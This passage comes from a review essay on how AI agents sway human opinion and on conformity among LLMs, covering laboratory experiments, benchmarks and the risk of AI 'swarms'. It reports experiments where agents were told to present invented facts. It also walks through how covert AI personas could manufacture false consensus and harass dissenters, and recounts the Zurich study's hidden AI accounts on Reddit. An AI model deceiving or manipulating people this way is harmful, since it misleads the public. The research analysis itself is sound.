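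The paper also contains some inconsistent numbers. It gives the number of participants as 93 in one place and 94 in others, and its count of exclusions gives 94. For one agent and for five, it prints the same average for the pressure people felt whether the agents agreed or disagreed with them. Each person had one discussion of each kind, so combining these averages should give the same overall figure as combining the averages for the two topics, but it doesn't. The topic figures are therefore safer to use.

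### Three opponents, one opponent, or dissent that spreads

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how many opposed the participant. As in the previous experiment, each person was alone with the agents. Other studies, such as *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), put agents into groups of people.

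The 127 participants lived in Britain or the United States, and their average age was 49. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant discussed one value question, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one factual question, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. They marked their opinion on a slider from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

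Lee and Lee assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The spreading-dissent condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On the value questions, the arrangement of the agents made almost no difference. By the end, people's opinions had changed by 15 or 16 points on average in every condition. On the factual questions, the average change was 39 points in the majority condition, 28 in the minority condition and 24 in the spreading-dissent condition. The gap between the majority and spreading-dissent conditions is about one standard deviation (g = 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.57).

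It makes sense that agents would have more influence on questions of fact, because someone who isn't sure whether koalas are bears can learn the answer from a well-informed source, but information alone can't settle whether people ought to tip. Participants also rated their own compliance as low on the factual questions, at about 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and these ratings did not differ reliably between conditions. This suggests that they mostly believed what they reported, though people may not like to admit giving in to chatbots.

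### Why moving more is not moving towards the agents

The 39-point figure is an average absolute change, so it counts movement towards the agents and movement away from them in the same way. If one person moves 40 points towards the agents and another moves 40 points away, the average absolute change is 40 points, but the average signed change, which counts movement away as negative, is zero. The signed change matters more for a test of conformity, and on the factual questions it did not differ reliably between conditions.

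The two averages together show how much movement went each way. In the majority condition, movement towards the agents and movement away from them add up to 39 points, and the difference between them is 16. Average movement was therefore about 28 points towards the agents and about 12 away. Both figures are averages over the whole group, including people who moved the other way. The table gives the results for all three conditions, rounded to whole points.

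| Factual questions, after four rounds | Absolute change | Signed change (towards the opposing agents) | Movement towards | Movement away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three opponents | 39 | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| One opponent, two supporters | 28 | 14 | 21 | 7 |
| Dissent that spreads | 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

Three opposing agents seem to have made people's opinions move more than one did, but in every condition about 70% of the movement was towards the agents. Of the 41 people in the majority condition, ten were closer to the agents' position after every round than they had been at the start, seven were further from it after every round, and the other 24 varied. Average confidence in this condition rose by 22 points, even though three agents were contradicting the participants.

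The design also shows how much the results vary by chance. For the first two rounds, the minority condition and the spreading-dissent condition were the same, with one opponent and two supporters. After those rounds, on average, people in the minority condition had moved 13 points towards the opponent, while people in the spreading-dissent condition had not moved. This gap is larger than any difference in signed change between the conditions at the end.

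The finding about absolute change holds in this check, but the effect is smaller. After two rounds, absolute change was 29 points in the majority condition, 22 in the minority condition and 15 in the spreading-dissent condition. The last two groups had received the same treatment by then, so they can be combined, for an average of about 19. Three opponents still produced more change, by around 0.7 standard deviations instead of nearly one.

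Some of this difference may come from the arguments people read. Song and colleagues gave everyone the same arguments, but Lee and Lee told each agent to keep adding new reasons for its side. People with three opponents therefore read about three times as many arguments against their opinion as people with one. Lee and Lee also had no condition without agents, so we don't know how far people's answers would have drifted anyway over five ratings.

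It's also unclear how often the agents misled people. Half of the factual statements were true, and the agents took sides based on the participant's first answer, not the facts. If a participant thought that koalas were bears, the opposing agents were right, but if the participant knew they weren't, the opposing agents had to defend a falsehood. Lee and Lee told agents that opposed a true statement to present an invented fact as if it were real. Their main analysis combines people who started out right with people who started out wrong, so a shift towards the agents could be a mistake or a correction.

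### What a lone dissenter did

One opposing agent had more influence than research on human groups would suggest. On the factual questions, people in the minority condition had two agents on their side but still moved 14 points towards the lone dissenter, almost as much as the 16 points people moved when facing three opponents. In Asch's experiment and in the Ghent test with two robots, a single ally had prevented most conformity.

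The difference probably arises because an agent that disputes a fact can give reasons, which may persuade someone who had been guessing. Asch's confederates only named a line, and the Ghent robots could say little in favour of a word. Some of the 14 points may also be unrelated to the dissenter, because a person who starts near the end of the slider has far more room to move back towards the middle, and therefore towards an opponent, than to move further out.

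Lee and Lee suggest that the dissenter led some people to reconsider their opinion more deeply, an early sign of what Moscovici called conversion. Several participants said that persistent disagreement had made them check their reasoning. In the minority condition, 14 of 43 people were closer to the dissenter after every round than they had been at the start, compared with ten of 41 in the majority condition, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' ratings of how far their real beliefs had changed did not differ between the conditions. Conversion is also supposed to be delayed, but the experiment ended after about 30 minutes.

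People did prefer the agents in the minority condition. On the factual questions, they rated the agents' trustworthiness at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 when all three agents opposed them. Lee and Lee credit the dissenter for the higher rating, but that rating averages the dissenter with two agents that supported the participant. The dissenter scored slightly lower than the supportive agents, but not significantly. People seem to have tolerated one opponent quite well but disliked having only opponents.

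*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* reports a larger experiment on dissent, with 480 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 120 in each of four conditions. An AI agent tried to persuade each person to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. In three of the conditions, a second agent, Yuu, joined the chat as another target of the persuasion. Yuu always expressed scepticism at first. In two of these conditions it switched to agreeing in the third of five turns, and in the other it remained sceptical until the end.

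Yuu had a clearer effect when it resisted persuasion than when it gave in. People who saw it resist changed their attitude 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, than people who talked only to the persuading agent. When Yuu gave in after a friendly chat with the person, attitudes changed 0.27 points more than without Yuu, but this difference was not statistically significant. When it gave in without that chat, attitudes changed about 0.16 points less than without Yuu.

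The participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn, and their ratings jumped when Yuu gave in. Part of this jump was probably just recovery, because Yuu's scepticism had kept acceptance low in the first two turns. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when they could see every message. Everyone who saw Yuu hold out had chatted with it first, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a stranger's resistance would have had the same effect.

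These results fit Asch's finding that a partner makes it easier to resist a group. But the persuading agent gave sensible advice about regular meals, and Yuu's resistance made people less likely to accept it. An AI dissenter can weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad, so its value depends on whether its objections are sound.

### Comparing a machine with a group of people

None of these experiments had a human comparison group. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) had one, but it compared a group of people with a single AI voice rather than several. In this study, from a Moscow laboratory, 165 people considered moral dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered on a video call with six confederates, four of whom spoke before them. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system, though an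 assistant was playing recordings. Some of these participants heard only the voice's answers, while others also heard a sentence or two of reasons. A control group answered the dilemmas alone.

In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the confederates or the voice gave an answer that most people would reject. According to Venerina and colleagues, the voice that gave reasons produced about as much conformity as the human group, and the voice that gave only answers produced about 0.8 standard deviations less than either. Their index of conformity is hard to interpret because they describe it as closeness to answers derived from the control group, even though they designed the scripted answers to contradict that group.

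After speaking, each participant also answered privately on a written form. People in the human group wrote something different from what they had said 56% of the time, so the group evidently produced a lot of compliance. For people who heard the AI voice, the figure was under 3%, whether or not the voice gave reasons. One of them asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

This supports the view that one machine influences people mainly through information. It doesn't show that machines persuade as well as people, because the voice gave reasons and the confederates apparently did not. It also doesn't show how a group of AI agents would influence people.

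Some evidence suggests that machines can exert some normative influence. Venerina and colleagues cite work by Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson in which people conformed to an AI system partly because disagreeing with it was uncomfortable. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites a 2024 study by Konrad Bocian, Lazaros Gonidis and Jim Everett as evidence that AI avatars can put pressure on people's moral judgements. A good test would compare the influence of three people with that of three AI agents giving the same reasons, and would collect participants' spoken and private answers.

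### Whether copies of one model count as separate sources

In both experiments with groups of opposing agents, the agents' agreement was no evidence that they were right. Song and colleagues scripted the arguments, and Lee and Lee told each agent which side to take, so the agents would have agreed whatever the truth was. Their arguments could still have merit, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many agents make it.

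AI agents are not usually instructed to agree, but agents that run on the same LLM are likely to share many of its mistakes, so their agreement mainly shows that the model's answer is stable. Stability has some value, because a model that gives a different answer each time is probably guessing. But a model can be consistently wrong, and asking more copies of it will not reveal the error.

Counting all agents on one model as a single source is sometimes too strict. If one agent has read a contract and another has searched the court records, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two agents that rely only on their training. Its strength depends on how much separate information each agent has and how likely each is to make the same mistake as the others. Users can rarely judge either from a chat window, where each agent has its own name and perhaps its own face.

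Song and colleagues suspect that people already discount such agreement because they see AI agents as one system repeating itself. They base this partly on earlier research about how people see AI, and did not test it. Lee and Lee have more direct evidence from their participants' comments. One participant who faced three opposing AIs wrote that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted" and wondered why nobody raised a counterpoint. These comments call for some caution because, in another one attributed to the same condition, a participant reported that all the AIs had agreed with them, which the design should have made impossible.

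*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes the comments of the same 127 people in more detail. When the agents seemed repetitive or unresponsive, participants often inferred that the agents were coordinating, and became more attached to their own opinion. Some people who had two agents supporting them dismissed those agents as "yes-men" and considered the dissenting agent more independent.

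Participants mistook the dissenting agent for an independent thinker, but it ran on the same model as the two supporters, and its instructions fixed its position just as firmly. Other apparent signs of independent thought also misled people. "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something," wrote one participant in the spreading-dissent condition, although Lee and Lee had scheduled the agents' changes of side in advance. Exact years and definitions convinced another participant on a factual question, but some of the agents had instructions to make up such details.

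Being suspicious of a group's agreement is less useful than knowing where it came from. Suspicion did not stop many of Asch's subjects from going along with the majority, and it made some people facing chatbots hold their opinion more firmly, which helps only if they were already right.

Neither team tested what happens when people know that the agents share a model. An experimenter could tell half the participants that all three agents run on the same LLM and tell the other half nothing. If the informed half moved just as far towards the agents' position, labels that disclose a shared model would offer little protection.

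## Groups that mix people and AI agents

A person alone with several chatbots can only conform or resist. When a group includes several people, they can also influence one another, and the agents may adapt to them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, published in September 2026, Lin Chen and colleagues varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 to find out who conforms to whom.

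### A game of describing a shape

Everyone in Chen's game saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the players at random, and each partner wrote an English sentence describing the figure. They then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the sentences were. The human players, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that any partner could be an AI agent but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can process images.

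To score similarity, a program turned each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. The score for two sentences was the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, pictured as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the sentences have nothing in common. The group's agreement was the average score over all 276 pairs of players in the last round.

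| AI agents among the 24 players | Agreement | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | 8% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | 23% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | 4% higher |

The groups with three and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on different kinds of description. The words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. An LLM rated from 0 to 1 how much each description compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. People in the group with 18 agents also said they agreed less with its final description, so they had adopted wording they didn't much like.

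Some of the dip in agreement in the middle may come from the number of mixed pairs. If people settled on one description and agents on another, and neither group adopted the other's, every mixed pair would disagree. Of the 276 pairs, 23% are mixed with three agents, 46% with eight, 52% with twelve and 39% with 18. Agreement would therefore be lowest with equal numbers of people and agents and rise toward either end, even if neither group influenced the other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found something like this split in a similar two-player game. People formed conventions with people and models with models, but not with each other, and pairs of models kept writing long geometric descriptions.

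In Chen's game, though, people in every group with eight or more agents moved further towards the agents' opening descriptions than the agents moved towards theirs. With three agents, the agents seemed to move further, but three is too few to be sure.

### Why agents that start alike and change little pull a group

Before the agents interacted with anyone, their descriptions were much more alike than people's, because the same model generated them all. In the first 20 rounds, the agents also shifted less towards their partners' wording than people did.

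A simplified example shows why these two traits matter. Suppose descriptions lie along a line, and whenever two players meet, a person moves a fifth of the way towards the partner and an agent moves a tenth. An agent then has twice a person's influence on where the group ends up. Three agents among 24 players have 22% of the total influence, eight have 50% and 18 have 86%. If the agents started out scattered, their influence would largely cancel out. Because they start in nearly the same place, it adds up, even if no agent tries to persuade anyone or aims at a particular outcome.

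In this example the group always agrees eventually. Real descriptions are harder to blend, because nothing is halfway between "a sitting rabbit" and "a triangle above a square". Forty rounds may not be enough for one side to give up.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea in three more groups with eight agents each. Telling the agents to keep to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6%. It also more than doubled the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the words. Telling them to imitate their partners cut that ratio by 43% and left agreement about the same. In the last group, the agents ran on a smaller model that could not keep its descriptions consistent, and agreement was 0.73 instead of 0.53.

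With these extra groups included, the dip at one third is the best-supported result, because it appeared three times with the larger model. The extra groups also show that a share of one third does not always produce a dip. Changing the model made almost as much difference as changing the number of agents.

### Whether people resisted and then yielded

According to the abstract of Chen's paper, people at first resisted expressions from partners they took for AI, but gradually yielded to conformity pressure. The evidence comes from a questionnaire after the game, in which each person looked back at nine of their own rounds, judged whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with 18 agents, they were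 more willing when they thought the partner was an AI.

"Gradually" is misleading, because the comparison is between different groups, not between early and late rounds. The reversal also depends on the six people in that one group. Even the reluctance could have another explanation, since players guessed who was an AI from the sentences alone, and someone who finds a description stilted may both dislike it and attribute it to a machine.

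I would also question the term "conformity pressure", which here means that people were more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's average.

Players earned money for matching each other, up to 100 yuan in all, so they could earn more by using the group's most common description. Drivers follow the convention of keeping to the same side of the road for much the same reason, and they don't need to believe that the majority is right or fear its disapproval.

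The experiment is also smaller than its 127 human participants suggest. Only 79 of them were in the five groups that varied the share of agents, with one group for each share. The reported p-values, many of them below 0.001, treat the players in a group as independent observations, although they had influenced each other for 40 rounds. The p-values therefore can't show whether a second group with the same composition would reach the same outcome. Apart from the small payments, the players also had nothing at stake, because the task involved no correct answer and no opinion they cared about.

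### Opinions spreading through a network

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, May 2026) used a question that people do have opinions about, whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The experiment arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each a prepared statement, 14 saying yes and 11 saying no. At each step, a new participant took over a position, read the statements there and in the neighbouring positions, picked the one that this group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views better. After eight steps, an LLM coded every statement as 1 (yes), 0 (neutral or both) or −1 (no).

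The researchers measured division as the variance of these codes. The variance started at about 0.99 and fell to 0.45 in a network of people, to an average of 0.36 in networks of agents running on Grok-4-Fast, and to 0.20 in a network that was half people and half agents. In the mixed network, the "no" statements had disappeared by the end.

The half-and-half group agreed best here, whereas in Chen's experiment only the group with eight agents agreed less well than the half-and-half group. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two experiments measure different things. In the grid, two statements that both say red meat is harmful count as full agreement, even if they share hardly any wording. People and agents in the grid also started from the same prepared statements, while Chen's players each began with their own.

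The bigger problem is that the difference between the human network and the mixed one could be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues ran each of those networks only once. They ran the all-agent network 21 times, and their figures imply that its final score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is more than the gap between the other two networks. They call their results preliminary, and for now the results neither support Chen's findings nor count much against them.

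The task also asked for consensus. When the researchers told agents to give their own opinion instead of the group's, the all-agent networks ended up more divided, at 0.57 instead of 0.36. The human participants never got that instruction, so we don't know how much of their convergence came from being asked for consensus.

### When people do the opposite of the agents

The largest of these experiments rewarded people for choosing differently from most others. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups chose every day between two roads, each of which slowed as more players used it. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

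In groups of 50 agents running on a small GPT model, about 96% stayed on the crowded road to avoid the predicted rush. An agent on that road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few did, even after 100 rounds. The agents acted alike because they reacted to the same message in the same way, not because they copied one another. Each saw only the message and its own recent journeys. Agents from two other model families leaned in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road.

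Groups made up only of people stayed close to an even split between the two roads. In 24 mixed groups of 20, which included 240 people in total, the roads were used less evenly as the share of agents grew, but people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people.

So people do not always follow a majority of agents. In Chen's experiment, players earned more by matching others, and they moved towards the agents. In Ezaki's, players did better by avoiding others, and they moved away from the agents. In both cases people seem to have taken the agents' behaviour as given and adapted to it. Neither experiment shows people accepting a false belief from the agents.

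### Whether AI agents follow one another

AI agents can agree because they are built alike, as in the crowded road example, or because they see and follow each other's answers. The second is the machine counterpart of conformity. Researchers have tested for it by showing a model made-up answers attributed to other participants.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built a widely used test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers alone, then answers again after six other agents have all given the same answer. When the six were wrong, Llama3-70B changed 14.7% of the answers it had got right alone, and GPT-4o changed 24.4%. When the six had been right in earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer, the figures rose to 44.4% for Llama3-70B and 37.9% for GPT-4o.

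The paper reports a "conformity rate" for Llama3-70B of 69.9% with a majority of six and 32.6% with a majority of three, but this looks more like distrust of the group than conformity. In this version of the test, the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right, and the model gave up its own correct answer even though the others had just given it too. Unanimity still seems to matter, because much of the drop came when the first of the six gave a different answer. With another model, Qwen2-72B, a single dissenter seemed to raise the rate.

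Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current ones, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. The models filled in the missing word in sentences such as one describing how a surgeon stays amid the chaos of an emergency room. Each model answered every question 100 times, which showed how likely it was to choose each word. If a model chose "calm" 80 times and "composed" 20 times, for example, the researchers then told it that the other participants had all chosen "composed" and counted how often it switched.

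When the group's word was one the models sometimes wrote anyway, they chose it 49 percentage points more often with ten other participants. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never written but that meant nearly the same, and zero for one that changed the sentence's meaning. With only one other participant, the increase for a word the model already used was 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. The increase varied by model, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

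This resembles the card game with robots, where people followed the group when several answers were reasonable. Switching from "calm" to "composed" does no harm. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not try it.

Who the other participants are also seems to matter, though the findings conflict. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by showing them the wrong answers of seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the others had no label, 17.4% when the model and the others were all described as AI assistants, and 11.8% when the others were described as human. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested a different set of 12 open models on judging lines, colours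 and dots, and found that they followed the group less when its members were called chatbots. The results also differ on the effect of allies, meaning participants who give the correct answer. In Bellina's tests, a few correct answers among the wrong ones markedly reduced errors. In Soffer's, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no difference, and when the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised the rate of adopting the wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%.

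Both sets of results come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason first, the basic rate fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most effects of group labels also shrank.

### Compliance in a machine, and the problem of play-acting

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for normative influence as well. The prompt told each model that it was at a meeting to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple, that it privately preferred one, and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Four models went along with the colleagues more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so only when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations or that the group would go on working together.

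Since neither fruit is correct, trust in the colleagues' knowledge can't explain the difference. A model also has no standing in a group to lose. It may have learned from human writing how people vote when others are watching, or it may treat the mention of an evaluation as a hint about which answer is expected.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied the same question by looking in the models' internal activity for the premise they had started from. The share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% for one model to 90% for another, and the study reports that those agents could still represent their original premise. This resembles Moscovici's compliance without conversion. In two of the four models, though, merely mentioning an alternative weakened the trace of the original premise about as much as giving in did, so a weak trace is poor evidence that the majority changed anything.

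A more basic problem with all these tests is that models learn from text that describes Asch's experiment and its result, so a model that recognizes the set-up may give the answer expected of a subject. At least one open model ignores a wrong majority on the line task but follows the majority most of the time when the prompt says that this is Asch's experiment. A high score on a copy of a famous experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave at work.

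The objection is strongest for tests that use Asch's lines, weaker for BenchForm's reasoning questions, and weakest for the sentences with a gap. A model imitating Asch's subjects should accept absurd answers, because the experiment is famous for subjects doing so. But the current models rarely accepted a word that changed the meaning, which suggests that they used the other answers as information about which word fits.

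### What changes when there are more agents

The agents in these tests all responded to a script, whereas Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, let agents influence each other and varied the size of the group. The agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. They gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't, and they remembered their last five meetings. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories.

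Groups nearly always settled on one word, but a single agent's preference was a poor predictor of which word. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

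Luck in the first few meetings decides the outcome in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out and a slight bias in how the model reacts to its memories decides the outcome every time. The group size at which this change happens ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

This is almost the opposite of Music Lab, where the same songs differed in popularity across worlds of about 700 people. Neither word in this game was correct, so getting the same answer from ten runs of a large population of identical agents would show only the model's bias toward one word, even though the result would look very reliable.

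Flint and colleagues studied groups in which all agents ran on the same model and any agent could meet any other. Agreement is less certain when groups are set up differently. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents met only their neighbours in a network. The typical run had three or fewer conventions left within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had settled on a single convention by round 400.

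### What agreement among agents is worth as evidence

How much a person should trust agreement among several agents depends mainly on how often the agents would all make the same mistake. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, about twice as often as expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as judges from the same company.

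When AI models share the same errors, a majority vote can be much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Even a small share of common errors can make agreement among agents much weaker evidence that their answer is right. As a hypothetical example, suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they share a blind spot that makes them all answer wrongly on 6% of questions, and their other mistakes are independent. A unanimous answer is then right about 93% of the time, only slightly better than one agent alone. Adding a thousand more agents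 with the same blind spot could not raise the majority's accuracy above 94%.

This assumes that the agents answered separately. If they saw each other's answers first, some may have switched, and the number that agree is even weaker evidence. A person who sees five agents agree should usually treat them as one well-informed source asked five times, unless the agents had different information.

Disagreement may be more useful, because when agents that tend to make the same mistakes still give different answers, the question is probably harder than a confident reply would suggest. In about nine out of ten of the Colombian law questions that the majority got wrong, at least one of the 15 models was right. But when most models are right, a lone dissenter is still usually wrong. Someone has to look up the law, because the vote alone isn't enough to tell which cases are the exceptions.

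## AI accounts posing as the public

In nearly all the experiments on chatbots and mixed groups, people knew that the other participants were or could be machines. Fake accounts on a social network hide that they are run by machines. If people believe the accounts are human, the operator can use them to exert the influence of a human crowd, including normative influence, which machines seem to exert only weakly when people recognize them.

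### The warning about AI swarms

The best-known warning about AI accounts posing as the public comes from 22 researchers, including psychologists, computer scientists and the journalist Maria Ressa. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people and platforms react. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Older networks of automated accounts tended to post the same text at the same time, which made them easier to detect.

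The argument is that one operator could run thousands of personas, or invented online identities. The personas would find and join communities that seem open to influence, use the local slang and gain followers. They would then express the same view in different words and like one another's posts, so that the view seems to have support from many independent people, perhaps on both sides of politics. This false appearance of agreement is called synthetic consensus. Readers would take it as a sign of what their peers think and adjust their own opinions. Some of those who still disagree would go quiet because they feel outnumbered or because the personas harass them, leaving fewer real people to challenge the false majority.

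Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as "conditional claims" and say the harms are most likely where platforms reward coordinated messages. The evidence is much better for some of the steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One operator runs many personas | Observed in real operations, with about a hundred accounts rather than thousands |
| The personas enter communities and gain followers | One bot did so in an experiment; larger effects come from computer models |
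| Readers take the agreement to be independent | Experiments with news articles, not with AI accounts |
| Apparent agreement changes beliefs | Many experiments with human confederates and false counts; little with hidden AI accounts |
| People who disagree keep quiet | Surveys find a weak link; the effect of bots comes from simulations |

For the second step, Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues, who simulated a social network. An experiment with real people offers some support. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added a bot to a social network. The bot argued for accurate beliefs, and participants shifted towards the truth. Many also chose to follow the bot, and they tended to follow people whose views were close to the bot's. The bot kept its influence even though it wasn't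 well hidden. In networks with the bot, 51% of participants reported interacting with a bot, compared with 22% in networks without one. But this bot argued for accurate beliefs, and one that spreads falsehoods might attract fewer followers.

In their experiment on red meat, Gaubert and colleagues also put unlabelled AI agents among people. Those agents had no view to promote, so the experiment tested the effect of AI neighbours rather than that of a campaign.

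A 2019 study by Sami Yousif and colleagues supports the third step. People who read several articles that all relied on one original source were about as convinced as people who read articles with separate sources. Later work suggests that people discount repeated sources when the connection between them is obvious, so whoever runs a swarm would try to hide that connection.

### What a false majority would have to achieve

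In Asch's experiments, three opponents had nearly as much effect on a person as a larger group did. If that result carries over to comment threads, a swarm needs only a few accounts to influence one reader. A thousand accounts would be more useful for reaching several hundred readers at once, each of whom would see a few accounts that seem to agree with each other.

The unanimity in Asch's experiments is much harder to reproduce on an open forum, because anyone can reply and a single dissenter can break it. A swarm should therefore work best in small communities or on subjects that few other people discuss. This may be why the warning emphasizes harassment so heavily, since driving dissenters away brings a campaign closer to unanimity.

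In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fall silent when they feel outnumbered, and that each person's silence makes the next person feel more alone. She called this the spiral of silence. In 2019, Björn Ross and colleagues simulated the spiral and found that bots making up 2% to 4% of a polarized network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. But the simulated people were programmed to speak less when they felt outnumbered, and real people show this tendency only weakly. A 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies by Jörg Matthes and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it, so perceived support accounts for around 1% of the variation in people's willingness to speak. The link was stronger in conversations with family and friends, whom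 AI accounts can't easily impersonate.

Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues to support the idea that a swarm could tip a community's norms. Groups of 20 to 30 people first settled on a name for a face in a picture. Confederates then pushed a different name, and they tended to win over the whole group once they made up about a quarter of it. As in Chen's tangram game, the players earned money for matching each other, so they had a reason to switch regardless of what they believed. A swarm would also need many accounts to make up a quarter of the active members in a large forum, but only a handful in a neighbourhood group.

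A swarm could do harm even if it persuaded nobody, by making real agreement less informative. If five independent sources that are each right 60% of the time all endorse a claim, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one operator controls all five and would have them endorse the claim whether or not it was true, their agreement raises the probability only to about 61%. Independent sources are fairly rarely unanimous, so even a small suspicion that one operator controls them makes unanimity much weaker evidence. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it teaches people to distrust everyone.

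The same researchers recommend simulating swarms with AI agents, partly to find the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. Its researchers asked 391 people for their opinion on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs, had them read comments on the topic, and then asked again. They also gave LLMs each person's starting opinion, demographic details and personality answers, and told them to respond as that person would. The LLMs did this poorly. The real people changed little overall, and on average moved slightly towards more balanced positions. A simulation will overstate the danger of a swarm if its simulated public is easier to sway than the real one, and understate it if that public is harder to sway.

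### The secret test on ChangeMyView

The most famous field test of hidden AI accounts took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that leads them to reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich had AI accounts reply to these posts without telling anyone.

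*Can AI Change Your View*, the team's summary of its results, explains how the accounts worked. For each post, LLMs drafted 16 replies, another LLM chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner after a delay of 10 to 180 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which an LLM had guessed from earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, so that its replies would fit the forum's style and unwritten rules.

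According to *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), 17% of the generic AI replies earned a delta, compared with 18% of the personalized ones, 9% of those in the forum's style, and about 3% of human replies. Personalization made no clear difference, and imitating the community seems to have made the replies less persuasive, which counts against the idea that a swarm gains its influence by blending in. However, the generic replies came from three different models and the replies in the forum's style from only one, so the gap between them may not be due to style alone.

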